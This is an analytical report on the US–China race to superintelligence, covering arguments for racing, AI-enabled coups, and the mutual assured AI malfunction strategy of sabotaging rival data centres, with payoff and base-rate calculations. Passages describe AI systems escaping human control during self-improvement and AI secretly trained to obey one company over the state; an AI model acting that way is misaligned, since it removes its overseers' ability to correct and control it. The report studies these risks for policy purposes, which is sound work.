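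The department now speaks of "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", using the term in the Trump administration's broad sense. Genesis spreads its money across hundreds of teams working on particular scientific problems, whereas the Commission wanted a race to a single goal. Genesis could still help a later bid for superintelligence, because it brings government data, national laboratories and companies such as Nvidia into one programme. In November Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

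### The case for a long lead

People who want the United States to race believe that someone will soon build AI that can change the balance of power. They fear that a dictatorship would use it to dominate other countries and make itself permanent. Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that any government that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also understand how much it could gain by breaking it.

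He also argues that a lead improves safety. A country two years ahead could pause for six months at a dangerous point, or move much of its computing power to alignment research, which tries to make AI reliably do what its developers intend. With a lead of only two months, either step would risk defeat.

In *2028* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects a neck-and-neck race to push companies into releasing models without proper precautions and to make governments reluctant to regulate. It wants tighter controls on chip exports and action against distillation, in which a developer uses a stronger model's outputs to train its own. It thinks democracies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months with these measures. It also expects safety talks with China to go better if the American lead is large.

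Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, so its forecasts should be examined carefully. But the companies' own policies support its claim about competitive pressure. Brundage notes in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each said they might relax their safeguards if competitors relaxed theirs.

Faster AI development might also help safety research directly. Researchers need powerful models to study, and those models may eventually do useful research themselves. If alignment research depends on access to the newest systems, slowing AI development would delay that research too.

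### Would a faster arrival be safer?

Sarah Kreps gives a different reason for speed in her own chapter for Kreps and colleagues. She fears a long, uncertain period before AGI, when governments cannot tell how close their rivals are or what they intend. Governments can count missile silos by satellite, but much AI progress happens in private code and data. Each side may therefore assume the worst and attack before it falls behind. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers knew little about each other's capabilities and limits and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

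Reaching AGI sooner would shorten that period. Kreps also hopes that AGI would make later crises easier to manage, for instance by forecasting how a rival would interpret a blockade. Governments and companies could keep their own systems but agree on common ways to test them, so that their forecasts would start to converge.

Suppose the period of uncertainty carries a 2% risk of war each year. The total risk is about 33% over 20 years, but only about 10% over five. If rushing raised the yearly risk to 8%, however, five years would be about as dangerous as 20 years at 2%. Kreps's argument therefore depends on how much rushing adds to the risk.

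Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that rivals can observe each other's test results and use of computing power. Recent progress makes the long timetable doubtful, and a shorter wait leaves less uncertainty to remove. Openness would also be hard to combine with a secret national project. She wants governments to treat AGI as shared infrastructure rather than a secret weapon, so her argument supports fast, visible development much more than it supports Aschenbrenner's plan.

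### Why a race could provoke an attack

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing from its supporters' own assumptions, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and put their survival first. China and Russia would then see an American project as a threat to their existence, and might consider a limited attack on data centres or chip factories less dangerous than letting the project finish.

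They consider three ways in which the United States might avoid this danger:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do. In that case they would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- It might hide the project. But foreign intelligence services could watch its power use, construction, supply chains and researchers.
- Its rivals might expect to win. They would probably believe this only if the race were close, and then the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

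A national project would gain the United States little if China could steal the results, but security good enough to prevent theft would give China more reason to attack. Moving the whole project to one protected site would also give an attacker a single target. Hendrycks and colleagues warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a crash programme would be visible and open to attack, and propose basing deterrence on that vulnerability.

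Aschenbrenner accepts that an adversary might attack the data centres and wants the government to defend them. He would also offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them if they gave up their own projects. The promise might reassure some states, but nobody could enforce it after the United States had won, which is an example of Fearon's commitment problem.

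A long lead also makes the race more dangerous in one respect. A two-year lead might give the leader enough time to solve urgent safety problems, but it would also give China two years in which it expected to lose and could still act. A short lead gives the rival more hope of catching up but leaves the leader little time for caution. A country that races therefore needs a lead long enough for safety work but not so long that it drives the other side to attack.

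Katzke and Futerman argue that the project could fail even if nobody attacked it. A decisive advantage probably requires very rapid improvement, since slower progress would let rivals catch up or intervene. Rapid improvement also leaves less time to learn how to control the system. If the system could be controlled, a few officials or executives would command a force stronger than any army, including their own country's.

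### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust?

Katzke and Futerman think the choice of whether to race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same, and would race only out of fear that the other would not. People who argue for racing often treat the choice as a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

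*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with the prisoner's dilemma and revises its payoffs to reflect the dangers of a race and doubts about its rewards. The numbers below are illustrative, and only comparisons within a column matter.

| What the two states do | Racers' view, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it | Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised payoffs |
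|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 10 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |

With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will too, so they think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. But this threshold depends on the low value, 2, that they assign to winning alone. If a government valued winning alone at 9, it would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back, and at any value above 10, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

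Leaders may well disagree about the value of victory. Those who think loss of control is unlikely will rate it more highly. The threat to democracy may also not discourage the people who would hold the new power, and an authoritarian government might welcome it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised payoffs make racing alone no better than mutual restraint. But under these payoffs, racing is still never worse than restraint, and it is better whenever there is some chance that the other side will race. Their case therefore depends on their further claim that each side's choice influences the other's. Suppose there were a 60% chance that China would hold back if the United States did, but only a 20% chance if the United States raced. The expected payoff to the United States would then be 1.8 for restraint and 1.4 for racing. If American restraint raised that chance only to 40%, racing would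 still be better.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government races despite a serious risk to humanity. The government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if it does not. If it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will build it. To change this decision, inspections would have to bring the 20% below 10%, but they would not have to remove all doubt about China.

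### What winning would be worth

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. There may be no single step at which AI becomes decisive. For example, a country with level-30 AI might dominate one with level-15 AI but not one with level-29 AI. Turning software into military power would also take time, because it requires factories to build drones and other weapons.

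Competitors can narrow the gap by stealing or distilling the leader's models, or by sabotaging the leader. A rapid cycle of self-improvement might still open a large gap, but it would also make loss of control more likely. If control were lost, no government would hold the advantage.

Even with perfect alignment, the winner might misuse an obedient system, or a frightened rival might start a war. Societies might also break down under rapid change or gradually hand over power to AI. Governments would need political agreements and new institutions to deal with these problems, and faster AI research does little to speed up legislation or diplomacy.

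Racing could weaken alignment research too. Safety tests are useful mainly if a developer can stop when a model fails them, but one that fears losing the race may continue anyway. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. Supporters of racing can answer that a leader could use its lead to make up the lost time.

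In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a true race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their models' weights. They warned that a government that declared a race could persuade its rival to start one.

### How large is the lead?

Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that American frontier systems were estimated to be "at least several months ahead" of the best Chinese ones. Later estimates are similar. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) uses benchmark scores to compare models that have downloadable weights with the best closed models available to the public. He calculated that the strongest Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind on 3 December. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7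 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reports a wider gap in cybersecurity skills, which are more relevant to attacks on military networks.

These comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. The leading American developers have stronger systems in-house, and Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories are also starting to keep their best models private. The real gap could be larger or smaller than the gap between released models.

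A leader that was three months ahead would end up three months behind if it paused for the six months that Aschenbrenner thinks safety might require. A three-month lead is also much shorter than the one to three years in his Gulf War comparison. He does think a few months could be decisive if AI began to improve itself rapidly, but a rival that stole the leading model could erase a lead of any length.

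The United States has a much larger advantage in computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis that expected the Chinese company Huawei to produce 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. More chips let American companies run more experiments and more copies of their models, so their lead could grow. Chinese developers have stayed close despite this shortage, through skill, distillation and gaps in the export controls. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* considers it unlikely that either country will keep a decisive lead for long.

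### How a company could overpower its own government

A small group that wants to seize power normally needs soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can refuse to help. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in the Forethought paper *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing those people's work. They warn of AI workforces loyal to a single leader, secret loyalties that developers build into systems used by others, and exclusive access for a few people to powerful abilities in hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design.

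An AI company might acquire such power before outsiders noticed. It would normally use a new model internally before releasing it. If the model greatly accelerated AI research, the company's private systems could become far more capable than any that officials had seen. The company could use these systems to find weaknesses in government networks and plan how to exploit them. If it also supplied AI to the armed forces, it might gain control of their weapons by secretly training that AI to obey it.

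Aschenbrenner gives a similar warning in *The Project*. He thinks a chief executive could plausibly overthrow the US government without the cooperation of the company's employees, because AI would have automated most of their jobs.

Companies already have first access to the sensitive abilities of the models they build, and they decide who else gets early access. In April 2026 Anthropic, a private American company, released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and combine them into attacks, only to partners it selected. With the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic warned that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first access to it.

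That is still far from being able to take over a country. Knowing about flaws in software does not give a company control of an army, and the police can reach the company's staff, buildings and power supply. The danger would become serious if AI could replace the people whose help a coup requires, or if the state depended on the company's systems.

### Why deterrence does not fit

A company has no cities or population to threaten with nuclear retaliation, and its government does not need such threats while officials can still arrest executives, cut off electricity and seize computers. If the company had already taken over the state's communications or armed forces, nuclear weapons would be of little use against people in the same country.

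A government's safety therefore depends on noticing the danger and acting early. Officials might hesitate because they fear that stopping the company would damage an economy that relies on it or give China the lead. The company could encourage both fears without breaking any law.

Foreign deterrence is also difficult to apply to a company. China could threaten to punish the United States for what an American company did, but the threat would work only if Washington knew about the project and could stop it. Sabotaging the company's data centre would pressure the company directly, but it would still be an attack on American territory.

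### Law, outside assessors and nationalization

Domestic law has an advantage over treaties because a government can enforce it without risking a war. Such laws could require companies to report their strongest internal models, protect employees who reveal wrongdoing, and ban hidden loyalties. The armed forces could buy AI from several suppliers and have independent experts inspect it. These measures require officials who understand the technology and can keep up with it.

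Outside assessors could provide some of that expertise. In his 2025 chapter, Brundage complained that external testing before a release often lasted only days or weeks. Companies have since allowed closer scrutiny. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (October 2026) announced that six staff from the nonprofit evaluator METR would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) described agreements with four outside organizations. These assessors may see dangerous internal models before the public does. But they work under agreements with the companies, and although they can raise an alarm, they have no power to shut anything down.

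Nationalization would put elected leaders in command but would not remove the danger of a coup. Katzke and Futerman point out that the officials running a government project would also gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country. A president with an obedient AI workforce might need fewer of the generals and civil servants who could refuse illegal orders. Merging the AI companies would also remove competitors that might expose or resist one another.

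Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, and that Congress know about it, unlike the original Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman add that the AI would have to follow constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. This rule would be useful only if people outside the project could check that the operators had not removed it.

### How a rival would tell the difference

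A Chinese analyst looking at a large American data centre could not easily tell whether it served a company or a secret government programme, because the building, chips and electricity use might be identical. Better evidence of a government programme would include classified contracts, military guards, DX-rated orders, and researchers who stopped publishing and moved to a restricted site. A merger of competing laboratories would be an even clearer sign. Open sales, foreign staff and published model weights would suggest an ordinary business.

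Each of these signs can mislead. Aschenbrenner's preferred project might remain nominally private, so it could look like normal defence contracting to outsiders. Observers could make the opposite mistake about the Genesis Mission, which funds hundreds of scientific projects, because officials compare it to the Manhattan Project and call its subject "Super Intelligence". Kreps adds that companies have their own timetables and incentives, which can make a government's intentions harder to read.

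The difference between a government project and a private one may also matter less to a rival than it does in law. If the US government could take over a successful private project within days, China would have to plan as though the government controlled it. To reassure China, the United States would need to show both who owned the company's systems and what the government could not do with them.

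## How mutual assured AI malfunction is meant to work

A government may give up trying to build superintelligence alone if it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call the strategy based on this idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models, when the paper was published.

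Under MAIM, a state would threaten to sabotage any rival project that looked like a bid for dominance, and would accept that rivals could do the same to its own. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes this as a state limiting its own AI development while threatening sabotage to make rivals limit theirs. The regime could start without a treaty, because each state would rely on its own spies and hackers.

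### A threat whether or not the rival keeps control

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains that a superintelligence built by one state could undermine its rivals' security if the state controls it, and everyone's security if the state loses control. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whatever they think about AI safety.

In the earlier examples, a trailing state valued its rival's victory at −60 and loss of control at −100. The expected value of letting the rival's project finish is −64 if the state sees a 10% chance of loss of control, and −80 if it sees a 50% chance. Even perfect safety research would only raise this value to −60. Such research might do more to reassure the rival's allies, who have less to fear from its victory but could still die in an accident.

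The most worrying route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", Hendrycks and his co-authors' term for AI systems carrying out AI research entirely on their own and building their own successors. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview, Hendrycks gave the example of a company with about 200 researchers that might run 100,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. That would equal ten million human researchers, or 50,000 times the original staff. Progress would not speed up by as much, since experiments also need chips and time, but a lead of a few months could become very large. Human oversight would also be weakest during a recursion, so the same process could lead to loss of control.

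Hendrycks and colleagues reject three other strategies. They argue that leaving developers alone would not deal with either danger, and that a moratorium would be unstable because either side could break it at any time. They also expect a national bid for monopoly to invite sabotage.

### Why they expect sabotage to work

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the largest AI projects are easy to find and hard to protect. These projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres whose size and heat make them hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax by the standards of state intelligence services. The supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A company could fix some of these weaknesses, but the work would take time and money away from the race.

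A threat of sabotage can deter even if the sabotage might fail. Suppose a government values lasting control at +10, restraint by both sides at 0 and a wrecked project at −5, for the wasted money and equipment. If it is sure that it could control superintelligence, it should hold back when it thinks its rivals have more than a 67% chance of stopping the project. If it also sees a 5% chance that a finished system would escape control, which it values at −100, the threshold falls to about 47%, because the risk of an accident adds to the deterrent effect of possible sabotage.

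The calculation assumes that holding back is safe. A government that stops its own project has to believe that it could also stop its rival's, because otherwise it would be accepting defeat. Both sides' projects therefore have to be vulnerable. States in a race also want to slow their rivals down, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that mutual deterrence leads both sides to slow their own work instead of speeding it up.

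### Description and recommendation

MAIM is both a claim that AI superpowers already have the means and motive to disable each other's AI projects and a plan for them to recognize this situation and make it more stable.

Hendrycks and his co-authors have stated the claim with varying confidence. Their paper calls MAIM the default and says that it "already" describes the strategic picture. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME essay published at the same time, they expected it to "become the default regime" as governments recognized the danger. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later, not claiming that Chinese officials already thought this way.

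The weaker version is easier to defend, because exposed data centres and lax security show that states could sabotage each other's projects but not that they expect to. A government that has never considered the threat will not hold back because of it. By September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja were calling the default "unstructured preemption", in which frightened states attack without agreed limits or signals. They used MAIM to mean the more orderly regime that governments could build from it.

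Supporters want governments to act. Varun Krovi, who runs a linked advocacy group, described the strategy as "a call to action" in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks's online post about the paper, complained that it presented what its authors wanted as inevitable. Hendrycks and his co-authors address a different worry by saying that they are not advocating attacks. They want the threat to be believable enough that nobody has to carry it out.

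### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is an ordered list of hostile steps, from spying to open war, that each side can use to interpret the other's moves. The lowest step on the MAIM ladder is espionage, which states already routinely conduct against rivals. A state has to know what a rival is building before it can decide whether to interfere.

Covert sabotage comes next. The attacker secretly makes a project fail or perform badly, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. The victim may not know who was responsible, or even that anyone was, which makes retaliation less likely. A state can therefore accept a lower chance of success than it would need for an open attack. But the attack can't serve as a warning if nobody notices it.

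An overt cyberattack visibly disrupts a data centre or its power supply, signalling to the victim that its rival objects and is prepared to go further. If that fails, leaders might consider a physical attack on the data centre. The highest level of escalation is wider hostilities, in which a state threatens targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and Hendrycks called them "pretty needless" in the podcast interview. Others now discuss such attacks openly. In September 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that a former national security official wanted the United States to begin preparing drills in response to China's AI development. The headline refers to strikes on Chinese data centres to stop China from reaching AGI.

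### Keeping sabotage from starting a war

Most of the stabilizing measures are meant to keep limited sabotage from escalating. The victim might misread an attack. If an American data centre lost power, officials in Washington might think that China had begun a general attack on the electricity grid. To prevent this, the AI powers would discuss the escalation ladder in advance, so that each knew what the other might do and why. They would also make clear that they were able and willing to act, because a capability cannot deter rivals who don't know about it. The TIME essay by Hendrycks and his co-authors urges the United States to expand its cyberattack capabilities and its surveillance of rival AI programmes.

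An attack on a data centre could also harm a city. A power station that supplies a data centre may also supply homes and hospitals, and a missile aimed at a building in a suburb may kill people nearby. Governments could reduce this risk by putting the largest data centres in remote places. Hendrycks compares this to "city avoidance" in nuclear strategy, the policy of aiming at military bases instead of cities. A drawback of the nuclear policy was that weapons aimed at a rival's forces can also threaten its ability to retaliate. Remote data centres do not raise this problem, because MAIM depends on data centres staying vulnerable.

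A state might also attack the wrong project. From outside, a data centre running a model for customers can look the same as one training a dangerous model. A rival that could not tell them apart might sabotage both, or treat ordinary commercial growth as a bid for dominance. States therefore have to tie the threat to particular activities. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" would be too vague a limit, and propose intelligence recursion as a clearer one.

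Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction do not think the limit has to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Governments could start with a rough limit and clarify it through regular talks. But AI already assists AI research, so an outside observer would have to judge when people had stopped directing the work, which is harder than noticing that a power grid has failed.

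### Why the data centres should stay vulnerable

MAIM requires governments to leave their data centres vulnerable to sabotage, although a government that feared sabotage would want to protect them, perhaps in underground bunkers. If one side's projects became invulnerable, that side could make a bid for dominance without fear of sabotage, and its rivals would know this.

Hendrycks and his co-authors draw a parallel with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited the defences the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's missiles. The treaty originally allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors each. A larger defence would have threatened deterrence, because a country that struck first might hope to shoot down the few missiles its rival had left. Both countries therefore accepted some vulnerability in return for less reason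 to fear a surprise attack.

A bunkered data centre would be most likely to provoke an attack while it was under construction. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that burying a very large data centre would be extremely expensive and take years longer. During those years, rivals would know they were losing their chance to stop the project, which is the usual motive for preventive attack. They could sabotage the site before it opened or threaten something else that its owner valued.

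Protection against hackers could have a similar effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. Better computer security would remove the milder options and leave the ones most likely to start a war.

### Inspections by AI and joint off-switches

States would still have to rely on spies to judge whether a rival's project was dangerous, and spies make mistakes. Hendrycks and his co-authors want the threat of sabotage to push governments to be more open about their AI projects, since a government that lets others observe them is less likely to be attacked because of a rumour. Their model is the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, under which countries allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory.

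Flights can show where a data centre is but not what its computers are doing. Human inspectors could find out, but they might also learn commercial or military secrets. Arms control has faced this problem since the Baruch Plan. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could carry out the inspections. Such a system could examine code and commands on the site and report only whether the project was obeying agreed limits. Unlike a human inspector, it would not have to take any other information off the site. Both governments would need to trust that the system worked and that nobody had tampered with it.

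If rival governments shared an off-switch for dangerous AI projects, a worried state could use it instead of hacking a power supply or launching a missile. It would also have less reason to attack early out of fear that later sabotage might fail. Bostrom's plan to give several countries cryptographic keys to the same data centres would work similarly. In both cases, the data centre's owner would have to accept that foreigners could stop its computers, and must not be able to remove the switch secretly.

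These measures would require more trust than the basic threat does. Even arrangements that once suited both sides can end when one government decides to leave, as happened when the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020.

### What deterrence leaves uncovered

Sabotage threatens large, visible projects but would do little against a terrorist group that wanted to use a stolen model to make a biological weapon. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore add a nonproliferation policy, meant to keep dangerous AI away from such groups.

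Nonproliferation has three parts. Governments would track advanced chips, roughly as they track uranium, and stop smuggling. Companies would protect their models' weights from theft and build in safeguards against misuse, such as having the models refuse to help with weapons. Hendrycks thinks the United States and China could cooperate here, because neither gains if terrorists acquire biological weapons.

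The paper prioritizes protection against terrorists and disloyal staff over protection against superpowers, which it describes as much harder to achieve. This suits MAIM, because foreign states could not monitor a company they could not penetrate. Aschenbrenner's plan, by contrast, needs a project secure enough to keep China out. The drawback of Hendrycks's approach is that a spy who can see what a project is doing may also be able to copy the model.

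The remaining part of the strategy is competitiveness. States would continue to compete in drones, robotics, chips and the use of AI throughout their economies, but not to be first to superintelligence. Hendrycks's main worry for the United States is Taiwan. He told Frazier and colleagues that Western-allied countries contribute more than 90% of the value of AI chips, but that the supply chain ends in Taiwan. He cited forecasts of at least a 20% chance that China would invade the island this decade. The paper recommends building more chips at home, passing clear laws for AI agents and adopting policies to limit political unrest from automation.

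Domestic chip factories would protect the American economy and armed forces, and would make the United States less likely to panic if it lost access to Taiwan. They would also remove one of the weaknesses that, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, make sabotage possible. Deterrence would then depend more on data centres staying exposed to sabotage.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, and both regimes rely on shared vulnerability. But the threats work differently.

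| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What each side threatens | The rival's cities and population | The rival's AI projects |
| What triggers the threat | A nuclear attack | A project that seems likely to produce superintelligence |
| When a state carries it out | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the target loses | Much of its society | Time, money and equipment, and possibly lives if the conflict escalates |
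| Who can carry it out | A state whose nuclear forces survive the attack | Any state that can reach the project in time |
| What keeps the threat believable | Weapons that the rival cannot destroy | Projects that the rival does not put out of reach |

Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack. A state with missile submarines can respond even after enemy warheads have landed, so it doesn't need to act on an uncertain warning. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may permanently lose its chance to act, because a finished superintelligence might protect its owner from any response. The state therefore has to act on a judgement about what a project will become. The trigger is also less clear than a nuclear explosion. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists a clear red line among the conditions that make mutual assured destruction work.

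A threat to disable a data centre is easier to believe than a threat to destroy a country, since carrying it out is less likely to be suicidal, but it is also less frightening. States could use the lower steps of the escalation ladder several times without deterrence collapsing, whereas one nuclear exchange would mean that it had failed. A saboteur can even stay anonymous, since, as Hendrycks and Khoja note, a government that expects its project to be sabotaged has a reason to hold back even if it wouldn't know whom to blame.

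MAIM also gives more power to countries that are behind. Russia has little chance of building superintelligence first, but it could still threaten to disrupt an American or Chinese project. That threat might be worthless once the project succeeded.

Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM "preemption" and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. It is closer to preventive attack, because a state that sabotages an AI project fears what its rival could do once stronger, even though the rival may have no plan to attack anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is itself coercive and could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. Their argument rests on the commitment problem that Fearon described. They write that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. MAIM tries to prevent the shift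 in power that would make such a promise necessary, rather than to make the promise believable.

### How the standoff is supposed to end

Nuclear deterrence has lasted for decades, but Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM, in which states threaten each other's data centres, to hold only "for some years", until governments can move to a regime based on verification.

The threats are meant to help bring about an agreement to limit AI development. A government that distrusts its rival will not accept a voluntary halt unless it can detect cheating and stop it. Spying and sabotage would give it crude ways to do both from the start. Inspections could then replace some of the spying, and states could agree on more precise limits once they could verify them. The result might resemble the treaty that MIRI proposes, except that states would be able to enforce it before they signed it.

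Superintelligence might still be built eventually. Hendrycks and colleagues write that if humanity ever attempts an intelligence recursion, it should do so in "a controlled environment with extensive preparation and oversight", without the competitive pressure that leads people to accept high risks. In the podcast interview, Hendrycks suggested that states might accept such a project if several of them took part or if it came with a clear plan for sharing the benefits, though he thought this would be much later. The participants would first have to agree on how safe the project had to be and who would give the system its instructions.

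## Objections to mutual assured AI malfunction and the replies

For the threat of sabotage to keep the peace until governments agree on inspections, rivals must be able to find dangerous projects, disrupt them and avoid a war. Three RAND analysts doubted that rivals could do any of this in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). MIRI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, raised similar objections.

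Hendrycks and Khoja's most general reply, published in September 2025, is that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would push states to attack even if nobody had proposed rules for doing so. This reply works against an objection only if the danger would be just as large without MAIM.

### Seeing what a rival is building

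A state cannot sabotage a project it has not noticed, and it may attack a harmless one by mistake. Jason Ross Arnold makes this case in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). In his example, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is close to superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service. They could also miss a powerful new model design.

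Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but better algorithms can matter just as much. DeepSeek built its R1 model for much less than American companies were spending on comparable systems, and the model's release in January 2025 surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. Intelligence agencies would also have to follow many laboratories at once, and each government would have reason to spread false information that made its progress look slower.

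Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they expect the threat of sabotage to push governments to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but needs a believable threat to obtain the inspections. The state could avoid this problem by threatening harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, but its rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

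The objection that states cannot detect rivals' AI projects only partly holds, since spies can already learn something about the largest ones. Running 100,000 copies of an AI researcher would take many chips, and a rival could probably find the buildings that housed them. The objection is much stronger for a project whose advantage comes from a new algorithm, which would not show up in satellite images.

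Even intelligence about physical objects can be badly wrong, and AI can introduce new errors. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) recounts that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce the report. American forces prepared to board the ship, and officials discovered the mistake shortly before the operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). A boarding party could have checked that report by searching the ship, but a report that a rival's AI was about to start building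 its own successors would be much harder to check.

### How often an alarm would be wrong

Even a fairly accurate detector can give mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that intelligence agencies assess 1,000 rival AI projects, of which 20 are real bids for dominance. If the agencies recognize 90% of the dangerous projects and wrongly raise an alarm about 5% of the harmless ones, they will raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

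The agencies will then raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones (5% of 980), so 73% of the 67 alarms will be wrong. They will also miss two dangerous projects.

| Share of projects that are dangerous | Share of alarms that are false if agencies flag 5% of harmless projects | Share of alarms that are false if agencies flag 1% of harmless projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73% | 35% |
| 10% | 33% | 9% |
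| 50% | 5% | 1% |

These error rates weaken the case for sabotage. In the earlier worked example, a trailing state that was sure its rival would win needed at least a 17% chance of success to justify deniable sabotage and 44% to justify an open attack. After one alarm in the 2% case, it should be only 27% sure that the project is dangerous. If it loses nothing when the project is harmless, waiting is worth about −16 instead of −60. Deniable sabotage then needs a 90% chance of success, and an open attack needs 93%.

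A government that ignored the base rate and attacked after every alarm would hit harmless projects nearly three times as often as dangerous ones. A careful government would therefore rarely act on one alarm, and a rival that knew this would have less reason to fear an attack.

With a second, independent check that had the same error rates, only 13% of the projects that failed both checks would be harmless, and the required chances of success would fall to 30% for sabotage and 53% for an open attack. But the agencies would miss 19% of the dangerous projects instead of 10%, and a single miss might be decisive. The checks would also not be independent if both relied on the same false information.

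### A limit that a rival can cross gradually

Even a government with perfect intelligence would have to decide which projects were dangerous enough to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an intelligence recursion, which means fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that a developer could approach this point in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

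AI abilities also tend to improve together. A company that trains a model to write better commercial software will probably make it better at AI research too, even without intending to. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often improve a model considerably after training by giving it new tools or further practice.

The last steps in automating AI research would speed it up the most. If AI did its share of the work almost instantly, the people doing the rest would set the pace. Research would then go five times as fast as before with AI doing 80% of the work, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. The need for chips and experiments would keep the real figures lower, but an outside observer could still mistake a very large acceleration for a small change in staffing.

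Hendrycks and Khoja defend their rough limit by comparing it to laws that forbid "unreasonable" conduct. People adjust their behaviour to such laws even though the laws don't list every example. If talks failed to clarify the limit, the rival could still learn from a small act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

Oscar Delaney of IAPS gives a similar example in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate. NATO countries have not said exactly what would make them shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew they would never shoot one down.

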